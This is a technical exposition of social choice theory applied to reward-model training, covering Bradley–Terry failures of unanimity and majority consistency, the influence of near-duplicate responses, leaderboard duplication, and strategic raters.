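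The same paper considers a second condition, **pairwise majority consistency**, which requires the scores to follow the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one without ties or cycles. Bradley–Terry can violate this condition even when scores are free. In the five-rater example, the majorities rank the answers long, medium, short, but the fitted scores put medium first. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew the vote shares for three responses at random, with each majority anywhere between 50% and 100%, Bradley–Terry departed from the majority ranking 16.6% of the time. The Borda theorem gives exactly one in six if raters compare all pairs equally often. Noothigattu and colleagues did not find these departures alarming, since they happen when a strong preference about one pair outweighs a weak majority about another. Violations of unanimity are harder to accept because no rater holds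 the opposite preference.

### One vector for every response

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, asked what happens when the scores are not free. A typical reward model first turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, its features, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. They hold the features fixed and study the last step:

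$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y\rangle = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}$$

Here $x_y$ is the list of $d$ features of response $y$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights that training adjusts. Each rater also has a list of weights, unknown to the developer, and ranks responses by the same kind of sum. A voting rule in this setting must return a ranking that some $\theta$ can produce. Ge and colleagues call the subject **linear social choice**.

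This restriction can change which answer ranks first. Suppose length is the only feature of the three necklace answers, and the medium one is exactly halfway between the others. A linear reward can then rank them from short to long or from long to short, but it can't put medium first. Fitted to the same five raters, Bradley–Terry puts long first with this linear reward, but medium first with free scores.

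More features allow more rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that a linear reward with $d$ features can produce any ranking of up to $d+1$ responses, unless the responses' features line up in some special way. When any ranking is possible, the swap argument works as before. But reward models usually score far more responses than they have features, and it may then be impossible to swap two scores without changing the rest.

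*Theorem (Ge and colleagues).* Suppose a rule chooses $\theta$ to minimise the sum of $\ell\big(r_\theta(y^-)-r_\theta(y^+)\big)$ over all raters and pairs of responses, where $y^+$ is the response the rater prefers and $y^-$ is the other. Suppose also that $\ell$ takes some value below $\ell(0)$, and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. Then for some raters and responses the rule breaks both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

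The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss, $\ell(t)=\ln(1+e^t)$, and other common choices such as the hinge and exponential losses. The condition on $\ell(0)$ rules out losses that a developer could minimise by scoring every response zero.

Every rater in this setting has a linear ranking, so a developer could satisfy unanimity by copying any one rater's weights. The failure arises because minimising the loss can produce weights that violate unanimity.

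### How a fit reverses a shared preference

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the clearest illustration, which uses only one rater. The rater's weights are $(\varepsilon, 1)$, and the three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-\delta,\delta)$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\theta$ has length one ($\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2=1$), the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at about $\theta=(1.00,\,0.004)$.

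| Response | Features | Rater's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the reward model scores B higher. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others almost entirely in the first feature. Putting nearly all the weight on that feature makes A's lead as large as possible and brings the total loss down to 1.32. Ranking C above B requires $\theta_2>\theta_1$, and any such $\theta$ of length one has a loss above 1.49. It would reduce the loss on the comparison between B and C by about 0.005 but add about 0.18 on the two comparisons involving A.

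The limit on length is essential here because, without it, training could keep lengthening $\theta$ in the rater's own direction, $(0.1, 1)$, until the model predicted all three choices almost perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a budget, which training spends mainly on the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences.

Disagreement among raters imposes a similar limit by itself. If 60% prefer one response and 40% the other, one term in the loss falls as the score gap grows and another rises, and their total is lowest at a gap of 0.41. When the disputed comparisons together cover every direction in the feature space, $\theta$ can't grow long in any direction, even if the developer sets no limit.

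The theorem's proof uses this effect. In a version with simple numbers, 60% of raters have weights $(1,1)$ and 40% have weights $(-1,0)$. Three responses have features $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The first group ranks them in that order and the second group in the reverse order, so each pairwise vote splits 60–40. The best fit to these three votes spaces the scores evenly, at 0.54, 0.27 and 0, and only $\theta=(0.27,\,0)$ produces those scores. The second feature gets no weight, although most raters value it as much as the first.

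Now add a near-copy of each response, so that every original comparison recurs four times and the best $\theta$ hardly changes. Give the copy of the last response the features $(-0.01,\,0.02)$. Both groups value it at 0.01 and the original at 0, so every rater prefers the copy, but its score is about $-0.003$. (The published proof by Ge and colleagues gives one group the wrong weights, a slip that, as Nasipuri and colleagues note, can be corrected without affecting the theorem.)

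A standard result on linear inequalities gives a geometric test for such failures. If some change in the features would be welcome to all raters, then a linear reward respects unanimity for every possible pair exactly when $\theta$ is a sum of the raters' weight vectors with nonnegative coefficients. No such sum of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ points in the direction $(1,0)$.

Reversing two near-copies makes almost no difference to the raters, but the reward model uses the same $\theta$ to score responses that no rater has seen, which may differ much more. Suppose the language model writes a response with features $(1,3)$. The first group values it at 4 and the previous favourite, $(2,1)$, at 3. The second group values them at $-1$ and $-2$. Everyone prefers the new response by one point, yet the reward model gives it 0.27 and the previous favourite 0.54. Reinforcement learning would steer the language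 model away from the new response.

### A rule that meets both conditions

One possible fix is to penalise the reward model only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantees pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. But it doesn't guarantee unanimity, and neither does any other linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. This is surprising because the ordinary Copeland rule also uses only those directions, and it always respects unanimity when every ranking is available.

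Their proof uses nine responses, each with four features. Eight have a value of 1 or $-1$ on one feature and zero on the rest. The ninth, call it S, has a value of 1/5 on every feature. S's score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight scores that largest absolute weight, so no linear reward can put S first.

Five raters each rank S second, below one of the four responses with a positive feature. No response is first for more than two raters, so S beats every other response by a majority. Any linear rule must still rank some response R above S. Ge and colleagues show that, for any such R, five raters could produce the same majorities while all ranking S above R. A rule that depends only on majorities would return the same ranking for those raters, with R above S, and so contradict all five.

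To meet both conditions, a rule therefore needs to know which preferences are unanimous. *Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto*, the rule that Ge and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Consider only rankings that some $\theta$ can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, choose the one that wins the most majority contests.
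3. With first place settled, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

At least one ranking always qualifies, because each rater's own ranking does. Checking whether a response can take the next place requires solving a linear program, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule needs only the majorities and the unanimous pairs, both of which a developer could estimate from samples. Besides meeting the two main conditions, the rule guarantees that a response most raters rank first comes first, and that moving the winner up on someone's ballot never makes it lose. But the rule can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of raters and a different one when they vote together.

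Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Rawat simulated the six-response example with noisy choices, repeating the simulation thirty times at each sample size. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, Bradley–Terry violated both conditions in every run, while the new rule violated neither. But both methods ranked the same response first, so a language model that wrote the highest-scoring of these responses would behave identically under either.

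That outcome depends on which response's copy causes the problem. If the copy of the top response differed from its original in the same way, Bradley–Terry would rank the original first even though every rater preferred the copy.

### More flexible functions

Bradley–Terry training can still break unanimity and pairwise majority consistency when the reward is more complex than a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, while keeping the raters linear. Three raters and two features are enough. The number of responses in their construction grows with the degree $k$ as $k(k+1)+2$, which is four for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten.

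In the four-response case, two raters care only about having more of the first feature, and one cares only about having more of the second. Three of the responses have features $(0,0)$, $(1.52,\,-2.04)$ and $(1.88,\,-2.76)$. The fourth has very slightly more of both features than the first response, so every rater prefers it to that response. The best fit is close to $\theta=(-1,-1)$, which penalises both features and so scores the fourth response below the first.

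A reward that penalises everything the raters want can fit their choices because of how the features vary together. In all but the fourth of these responses, a gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. The fourth offers more of both, but the difference is too small to affect the fit much. Penalising the second feature therefore raises the scores of the responses that the majority likes, and the penalty on the first adjusts the gaps between scores. For polynomials of higher degree, Hollender and Kraiczy add responses until no other polynomial of the same degree fits as well.

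They proved a similar result about unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, as long as the parameters have a suitable upper limit. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

Each of these results starts with a fixed function and then finds responses on which it fails. A network with enough parameters for its dataset could give every rated response its own best score and respect unanimity among those responses. That would not guarantee anything about the new responses the reward model has to score when it is used to train a language model.

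### Evenly spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the data. When the reward is linear, only the difference between the two responses' feature vectors matters in a comparison. They considered an ideal dataset in which these differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length.

*Theorem (Hollender and Kraiczy).* With such data, if at least two raters' weights point in different directions, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives a linear reward that respects unanimity for every possible pair of responses, including pairs no one has compared.

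No direction is special in such data, so for a $\theta$ of given length, each rater's part of the loss depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and that rater's weights, and it falls as the angle narrows. If every rater would welcome some change in the features but the reward doesn't increase with it, we can turn $\theta$ towards that change, keeping its length fixed, so that its angle with every rater's weights narrows at once. This lowers every part of the loss, so the original $\theta$ wasn't the best fit.

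Both requirements on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy found a counterexample in which the directions are perfectly even but the lengths trace out an ellipse. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Evening out the directions may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones, and it isn't yet known how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

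Pairwise majority consistency fails even with ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable for reward models. If 51% of raters share one set of weights and 49% share another, the condition requires the reward model to follow the first group completely, and to switch to the second if 2% of raters change groups. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two groups.

### How much slack the conditions require

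In October 2026 Nasipuri and colleagues took the features and comparisons as given and measured how far a linear reward falls short. They added a separate correction, or slack, to each response's score:

$$r(y)=\langle\theta,x_y\rangle+s_y$$

The method chooses $\theta$ and the corrections $s_y$ to minimize the corrections' total size, $\sum_y |s_y|$, while requiring the preferred response in every unanimous or majority pair to lead by at least a fixed margin $\eta$. It limits each weight in $\theta$ to between $-1$ and 1 because larger weights could make the corrections look smaller. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops some majority pairs to break it but keeps every unanimous one. Unlike leximax Copeland, it works even when the raters' rankings aren't linear.

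If the total slack is zero, some linear reward meets all the conditions. A positive total may only mean that the margin $\eta$ was too wide. For $m$ responses, the total is never more than about $\eta m^2/4$, and in the worst cases it is at least half that. A developer can therefore make the total arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough margin, so the total is hard to interpret without knowing the margin.

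The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a deployed reward model would have to use $\theta$ alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises $\theta$ for each pair on which $\theta$ alone falls short of the margin. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a topic for deliberation. Each trial combined 500 groups, with 768 features per statement.

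| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest slack | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Smallest slack, with penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The first row shows that reversals of unanimous preferences happen with real people's rankings and not only in constructed examples, though they affected only about one unanimous pair in 45. The improvement in the other rows is less informative because the researchers counted reversals in the same rankings they used for fitting, and their method directly targets those reversals, while Bradley–Terry is fitted to match vote shares. It is still unknown how well the new weights would work on unseen statements.

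### Whether anyone is ever unanimous

One objection to this work is that large groups almost never agree completely. If each rater independently picks the better of two responses 95% of the time, five raters will all pick it 77% of the time, but forty raters will do so only 13% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy accept that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. The rates reported for the deliberation data imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, but each group had only five members.

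The objection is weaker than it looks, because the reversals don't require perfect agreement. Fitted scores change gradually as vote shares change. If Bradley–Terry training reverses a preference that every rater shares, it will also reverse it when a small enough fraction of them dissent, which is nearly as bad.

Hollender and Kraiczy respond differently, by changing who the voters are. Some developers have people or AI models judge responses by written principles, as Anthropic does in its constitutional AI method. Each principle can then count as a voter, as Conitzer and colleagues had also suggested. With three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity is common and clearly worth respecting, since a response that is better on all three should score higher. The assumption of linear preferences is also more plausible for principles than for people, because some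 evidence suggests that language models represent certain concepts as directions in their feature space.

This makes unanimity a practical concern, but it also suggests a simpler solution than a new voting rule. A developer who knows which principle lies behind each judgment can train a separate score for each principle and add the scores with positive weights. If the scores are accurate, the total always respects unanimity. The reversals come from pooling all the judgments in a single loss. The same solution would work for people if the developer recorded who made each comparison and collected enough comparisons from each rater. However, someone would then have to decide how much weight to give one rater's scale relative to another's, which is the comparison between people that Arrow wanted to avoid.

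## How added and duplicated responses change the reward, from 2025

When every response has its own score, Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity, always returns a ranking and lets no single rater dictate it. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that its order of two responses can depend on what raters think of a third.

A third response can change which answer wins even if it isn't a good one. In the five-rater example, nobody ranks the short answer first, yet including it moves the medium answer ahead of the long one. Adding a near-copy of the long answer, perhaps with a slightly clumsier last sentence, puts the long answer back in front if every rater ranks the copy just below the original. The long answer then gets five votes against the copy and the medium answer gets only two, so the long answer wins 11 to 9.

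| Responses compared | Votes for medium | Votes for long | Gap in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium, long | 2 | 3 | long ahead by 0.41 |
| medium, long, short | 7 | 6 | medium ahead by 0.31 |
| medium, long, short, near-copy of long | 9 | 11 | long ahead by 0.47 |

The five raters' preferences between the medium and long answers never change, but at $\beta=0.1$ the last reward gap multiplies the odds of the long answer over the medium one by about 100.

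Arrow's condition concerns a fixed list of options, and here the list changes. This makes no difference for the Borda count, because a response that everyone ranks last gives each of the others the same number of extra votes. Leaving out the short answer therefore has the same effect on the order of the other two as moving it to the bottom of all five raters' ballots.

### Which responses the raters see

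None of this would happen if the Bradley–Terry model were right. If one set of scores reproduces every vote share, those scores still do so after someone adds or removes a response, and training with unlimited data will find them. A third response can change the relative scores of two others only when no set of scores fits every vote share, because the compromise then depends on which pairs are in the data.

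The responses in those pairs usually come from a language model, and nobody chose their mix for its effect on the vote. The mix can also shift during training. Suppose a developer collects comparisons in rounds, and a third of the answers in the first batch are short. That is more than the one-fifth needed for medium answers to come first, so the reward model scores medium answers highest and the language model learns to write mostly those. The second batch then contains few short answers, and a reward model fitted to that batch alone scores long answers highest. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but the language model now writes few of the short answers that medium ones beat.

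### Near-copies

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles, with variants that differ in phrasing, order of points or length. The number of variants of each answer that reach the raters depends on how the developer samples and filters responses, which has little to do with what people want. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

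Voting theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes the result, except that another clone may win if the removed one had been the winner. The two long answers are clones, so the Borda count is not independent of clones.

Instant runoff and ranked pairs satisfy independence of clones. But Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proved that with four or more candidates these rules lose the guarantee as soon as any fraction of voters, however small, ranks another candidate between two otherwise adjacent candidates. Maximal lotteries have the same weakness, according to Halpern and colleagues. In Scottish local elections, skating competitions and small deliberating groups, however, Delemazure found that removing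 one of two candidates changed the outcome less often the closer the two were to being perfect clones.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapted the condition to reward models. It represents each response as a vector (a list of numbers), such as the embedding a neural network computes from the text. Two responses are near-copies if their vectors are close together.

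*Definition.* A method of fitting rewards is **robust to approximate clones** if for every $\delta>0$ and every set of responses $M$ there is an $\varepsilon>0$ with the following property. Take any response $x$ in $M$ and add a new response $x'$ with $\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon$. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the rewards fitted before and after the addition, each time to the population's exact vote shares. Then

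$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |r'(y)-r(y)|\le\delta \ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } M.$$

The near-copies must get almost the same reward, and no existing reward may change much. This requirement is stricter than Tideman's condition, which protects only the winner. It applies only when the vote shares are exact, because with a limited sample, extra comparisons on a near-copy may add real information.

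Standard fitting fails the definition even when the copy is exact. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues uses three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 30% | C | A | B |
| 30% | B | C | A |

The raters choose with some noise, picking the better of two neighbouring responses 91% of the time. Overall, A gets 64% of the vote against B, B gets 64% against C, and C gets 55% against A. Adding up each response's vote shares gives 1.09 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.91 for C. Duplicating C counts the vote shares against it a second time, which adds 0.64 to B's total but only 0.45 to A's, so B overtakes A by 1.64 to 1.54.

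Since fitted scores follow the Borda order, A scores higher than B before the duplication and lower afterwards. At least one of the two scores must have moved by more than half the original gap between them. No choice of $\varepsilon$ can prevent this, because the copy is already at distance zero. ∎

The duplicate of C changed the winner without helping C. Copying a response benefits whichever response beats it most often, so someone could promote the medium necklace answer by adding more short ones.

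### Weighting the comparisons

Procaccia and colleagues repair the loss by giving less weight to responses in crowded areas:

1. Choose a region $S$ of the embedding space to represent all possible responses.
2. Assign each point of $S$ to the nearest response in the data. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the region's volume that response $y$ receives, so the weights add up to one.
3. Multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses, and add a small penalty that keeps the scores finite:

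$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y\neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y,y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

In their example, $S$ is a square with sides of length one and the responses are at three of its corners, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at $(0.9,1)$ reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

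As the copy moves closer to the original, their combined weight approaches the weight the original had alone. If raters' preferences change smoothly with the embedding, the copy's vote shares also approach the original's. The weighted loss then hardly changes, and because the penalty makes it curve upwards in every direction, its minimum hardly moves either. The fitted scores rank responses by a weighted Borda count, $\sum_{y'} w(y')\,p(y,y')$, in which a response counts as tying with itself.

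Suppose the necklace raters can't tell copies of the long answer apart and split evenly between them. Without weights, two copies tie the long answer with the medium one, and a third copy puts it ahead. If the short, medium and long answers each get one-third of the weight instead, the medium answer scores 0.63 and the long answer 0.57, however many copies there are.

The repair fails, however, for the near-copy in the first table, which all five raters rank just below the original. Long's wins over its copy raise its weighted score to 0.65, so long still beats medium. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each rater values near-copies almost equally and chooses between them almost at random. A developer could record every comparison between near-copies as a tie, which would rank medium first again but would also discard a preference that all the raters share.

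Real voters are somewhere in between. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, people declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. But the votes that picked a winner were unusually lopsided, as described earlier. Human judgments of summaries gave weaker evidence of the same pattern. When one model had written both summaries, the log-odds were 1.17 times as large as expected, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone.

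The repair also depends on the embedding, the distance and the region $S$, which the developer has to choose. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have almost the same embedding, though every rater would reject one of them. The weighted ranking also still depends on a distribution of responses. The weights replace the language model's samples with an even spread over $S$, which is meant to approximate a vote over every possible response. It isn't obvious that an even spread is the right distribution, since much of the embedding space may correspond to no sensible text. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method shifts the developer's task from detecting duplicates to deciding when two responses count as close.

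### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

Perhaps a voting rule should let a third option affect how it ranks two others. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that the good reason for Arrow's independence condition is to prevent spoilers, and that a weaker condition is enough to prevent them. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Counting only first choices elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

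Maskin's weaker condition requires the group to order $x$ and $y$ the same way in two profiles only if each voter orders them the same way in both and places the same number of options between them. Counting first choices violates even this condition. If Rubio's supporters move him from first place to last, Kasich wins, although no voter has changed the number of candidates between Kasich and Trump.

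The number of options a voter ranks between two others matters because it is evidence of how much the voter cares which of the two is chosen. Suppose a voter's utilities for three options are $r>t>s$, and an outsider doesn't know which option has which utility. If the voter ranks $x$ first, $z$ second and $y$ last, the gap between $x$ and $y$ is $r-s$. If $y$ is second and $z$ last, the gap is only $r-t$. Two of the necklace raters put the short answer between medium and long, while the other three put nothing between them. If utilities were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap would be 1/2 for each of the two raters and 1/4 for each of the three. Choosing long would then give the two raters a total expected loss of 1, while choosing medium would give the three a total of 0.75, so Borda's choice of medium would be right.

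Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets his condition along with several mild ones, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters, replacing continuity with a different condition.

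This is a good argument for letting third responses count, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem. Like Arrow, Maskin assumes a fixed list of options, and he treats a candidate who isn't running as one whom everybody ranks last. Under that assumption, when the near-copy of the long answer is added, three raters move it from last place to second, between long and medium. Because those raters now rank one more response between long and medium, his condition permits the group's order of the two to flip. The near-copy isn't a spoiler by his definition either, because that covers only options that some voters move from last place to first.

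The near-copy's position also doesn't show how much anyone cares. It ranks just below the long answer because the two are almost the same, and it would rank there whether the three raters liked the medium answer nearly as much or hated it. Maskin's inference requires that the outsider can't tell the options apart in advance. He defends this by supposing that society picks its voting rule before knowing what it will vote on. A developer picks a loss function in much the same way, but can then read the responses or compare their embeddings to see which ones are copies.

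### Duplicates in experiments and on leaderboards

Procaccia and colleagues tested their theory on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three groups of raters whose preferences followed the pattern in the proof. The researchers made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The second added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were close to copies of the food descriptions. Ordinary training gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With weighting, the average rewards were roughly the same on both datasets.

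The experiment shows that the effect persists in a small neural network where each response appears in only one comparison. It doesn't show how often duplicates matter in practice, since the researchers built both the duplicates and the disagreement into the experiment and used no human raters. They note that a language model's ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct groups.

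Near-copies may also change the votes if raters choose from more than two responses. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models pick the best of three answers. When the third answer came from a close relative of the model behind the first, rather than from an unrelated model, the odds of choosing the second answer over the first rose by about 10%, because the third drew votes mostly from the first. Much of this effect may arise because related models do well on the same prompts. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, it shrank to about 3%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

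On public leaderboards, duplicates have mostly revealed a simpler problem, which is that identical models can score differently by chance. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, so chance explains the difference. A company can still gain by entering several copies and publicizing the best score.

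In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much entering extra copies of a model can improve its best rank. They treated the leaderboard's scores from January 1, 2026 as the true scores and simulated new votes. One extra copy raised some models' best rank by seven places or more, and the gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair. Every simulated voter followed the same Bradley–Terry model, so this advantage would vanish with unlimited votes, whereas the reversal in the Paris experiment comes from disagreement and would remain. They propose making each company rank its own models in advance and capping each model's score at the lowest score among those the company ranked above it, so that a lucky second copy can't finish ahead of the first.

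Duplicate prompts can distort a leaderboard too. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept releasing whichever model would get the highest Elo rating, a score much like Bradley–Terry's. The models increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts happened to test most often.

So far, real near-copies seem to have barely changed the order of the main leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues adjusted the scores for the lopsided votes between related models, no model moved more than three places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Near-copies may affect a reward model more, since both responses in a training pair often come from the same language model.

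## Strategic raters and the median rule, from 2025

If a developer looked only at each rater's favourite length, extra short answers and near-copies would do no harm. In the five-rater example, preferences are single-peaked along length and the median favourite is the long answer. Adding an answer that is nobody's favourite does not change that median. Reward learning from the same five raters' preferences selects the medium answer instead.

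Suppose a share $q$ of the raters rank the answers long, medium, short, and the rest rank them medium, short, long. Medium's vote shares add up to $2-q$ and long's to $2q$, so reward learning puts long first only if $q$ is above two thirds, while the median does so once $q$ is above one half. The two methods therefore disagree between those values, as in the example, where $q$ is 60%. They would agree if the two raters who favour medium had ranked long second instead of last. Long would then win the Borda count by 8 to 7, and the median would still choose long because it depends only on first choices. The methods also agree whenever a single set of scores reproduces every vote share, since a higher score then always means a majority.

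If each rater's loss is the distance between the length they get and the length they want, the median minimises the total loss. Choosing long puts two raters one step from their favourite, while choosing medium puts three raters one step away. This argument assumes that every rater minds a step equally, which is as much a guess as the Borda count's assumption about gaps in a ranking. The better argument for the median is Moulin's theorem, which shows that no rater can gain by reporting a false favourite.

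### More than one dimension

Both arguments weaken once responses differ in tone, accuracy and caution as well as length. A developer can still take the median of each feature separately. If raters prefer responses closer to their ideal point, this coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof, but it can select a response when every rater prefers another. Suppose one rater wants only a joke added to the answer, another only a source and a third only a warning. Two of the three oppose each addition, so the median answer has none of them, yet all three raters would be closer to their ideal if the answer had a little of each. When all raters share an ideal point, though, the rule selects it.

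Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, showed that the total distance from people's ideal points to the coordinate-wise median can be up to about 1.55 times the smallest possible total. Jia also proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every group size and number of dimensions. Treating people unequally can lower the ratio for a small group. With four people and at least three dimensions, counting one person's report twice reduces the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41, but the advantage disappears as the group grows.

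The outcome also depends on which axes the developer chooses. The median for "length" and "detail" may differ from the median for "length" and "detail per sentence". The median point may describe a response that no language model can write.

### How raters gain by misreporting

Under the Borda count, the three raters who prefer the long answer have a reason to lie. They honestly rank medium above short. If some of them say the reverse, the totals change:

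| Raters who misreport | medium | long | short |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| one | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| two | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Each of the two raters in the last row changed only one answer, on a comparison that didn't involve the long response. In the fitted scores, medium goes from leading long by 0.31 to trailing it by 0.27. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds go from about 21 to 1 for medium to 15 to 1 for long. The two raters who favour medium can't retaliate, because they already rank long last.

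Under the median rule, the same raters gain nothing by misreporting. Three of them already get their favourite, and the other two can't move the median by naming a different length. Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that when the options lie on a line, the median also resists groups who coordinate their reports.

Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the link with Borda gives raters this incentive, but it depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that only chooses between two given options, at random, with the probabilities that Bradley–Terry predicts. Honesty is every rater's best strategy if utilities are weighted sums of known features, the model faces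 the same pairs in use as in training, and raters' answers contain no noise.

For example, if a necklace rater falsely says that short beats medium, such a model chooses short over medium more often, which the rater dislikes. This doesn't help long, because long's average win rate in the model's choices equals its Borda score, which stays the same. The lie helps the rater only when reinforcement learning searches for the response with the highest score, because then the order of the scores matters more than their size.

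### A model of strategic raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what a developer can do about such incentives. In their model, each of $k$ raters compares a fixed list of $n$ pairs. Rater $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta_i$. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with those weights. A strategic rater picks other weights and answers as an honest rater with those weights would.

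Raters in this setup care about the trained language model, not the labels themselves. Each rater's utility is the average reward of the language model's responses, calculated with that rater's true weights. The developer wants to maximize the average utility over all raters, which requires their utilities to be comparable.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first examined two existing methods that estimate each rater's reward separately. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises a cautious estimate of total utility. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. Neither is strategyproof. Their example for the first method has two raters and two responses:

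| | Features | Rater 1's utility | Rater 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response B | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. If both are honest, the method chooses A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

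The damage can be far greater. Suppose ten raters each value response A at 0.1 and response B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Response B also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows, B's reported total comes out just above A's. The true total then drops from 1 to 0.01, while the eleventh rater gains only 0.01. The rater gives up nothing by making this claim, because Bradley–Terry infers strong preferences from consistent choices.

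This is a worst case, and it requires the other ten raters to have mild preferences. One rater couldn't outweigh ten who felt as strongly as the method allows.

### The cost of making honesty optimal

A developer might respond by accepting only strategyproof methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that this can be very costly.

*Theorem (Kleine Buening and colleagues).* In the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the highest possible average utility, no matter how many comparisons each rater makes.

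The proof turns reward learning into an election:

1. Take any election with $k$ voters. Make each candidate a response with a feature of its own, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking.
2. Turn each voter into a rater who values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing, in the right order.
3. Apply the method to these raters and declare the response it selects the winner. This defines a voting rule, and if the method is strategyproof, so is the rule.
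4. If the method doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities: the rule is a dictatorship, or at most two responses can ever win.
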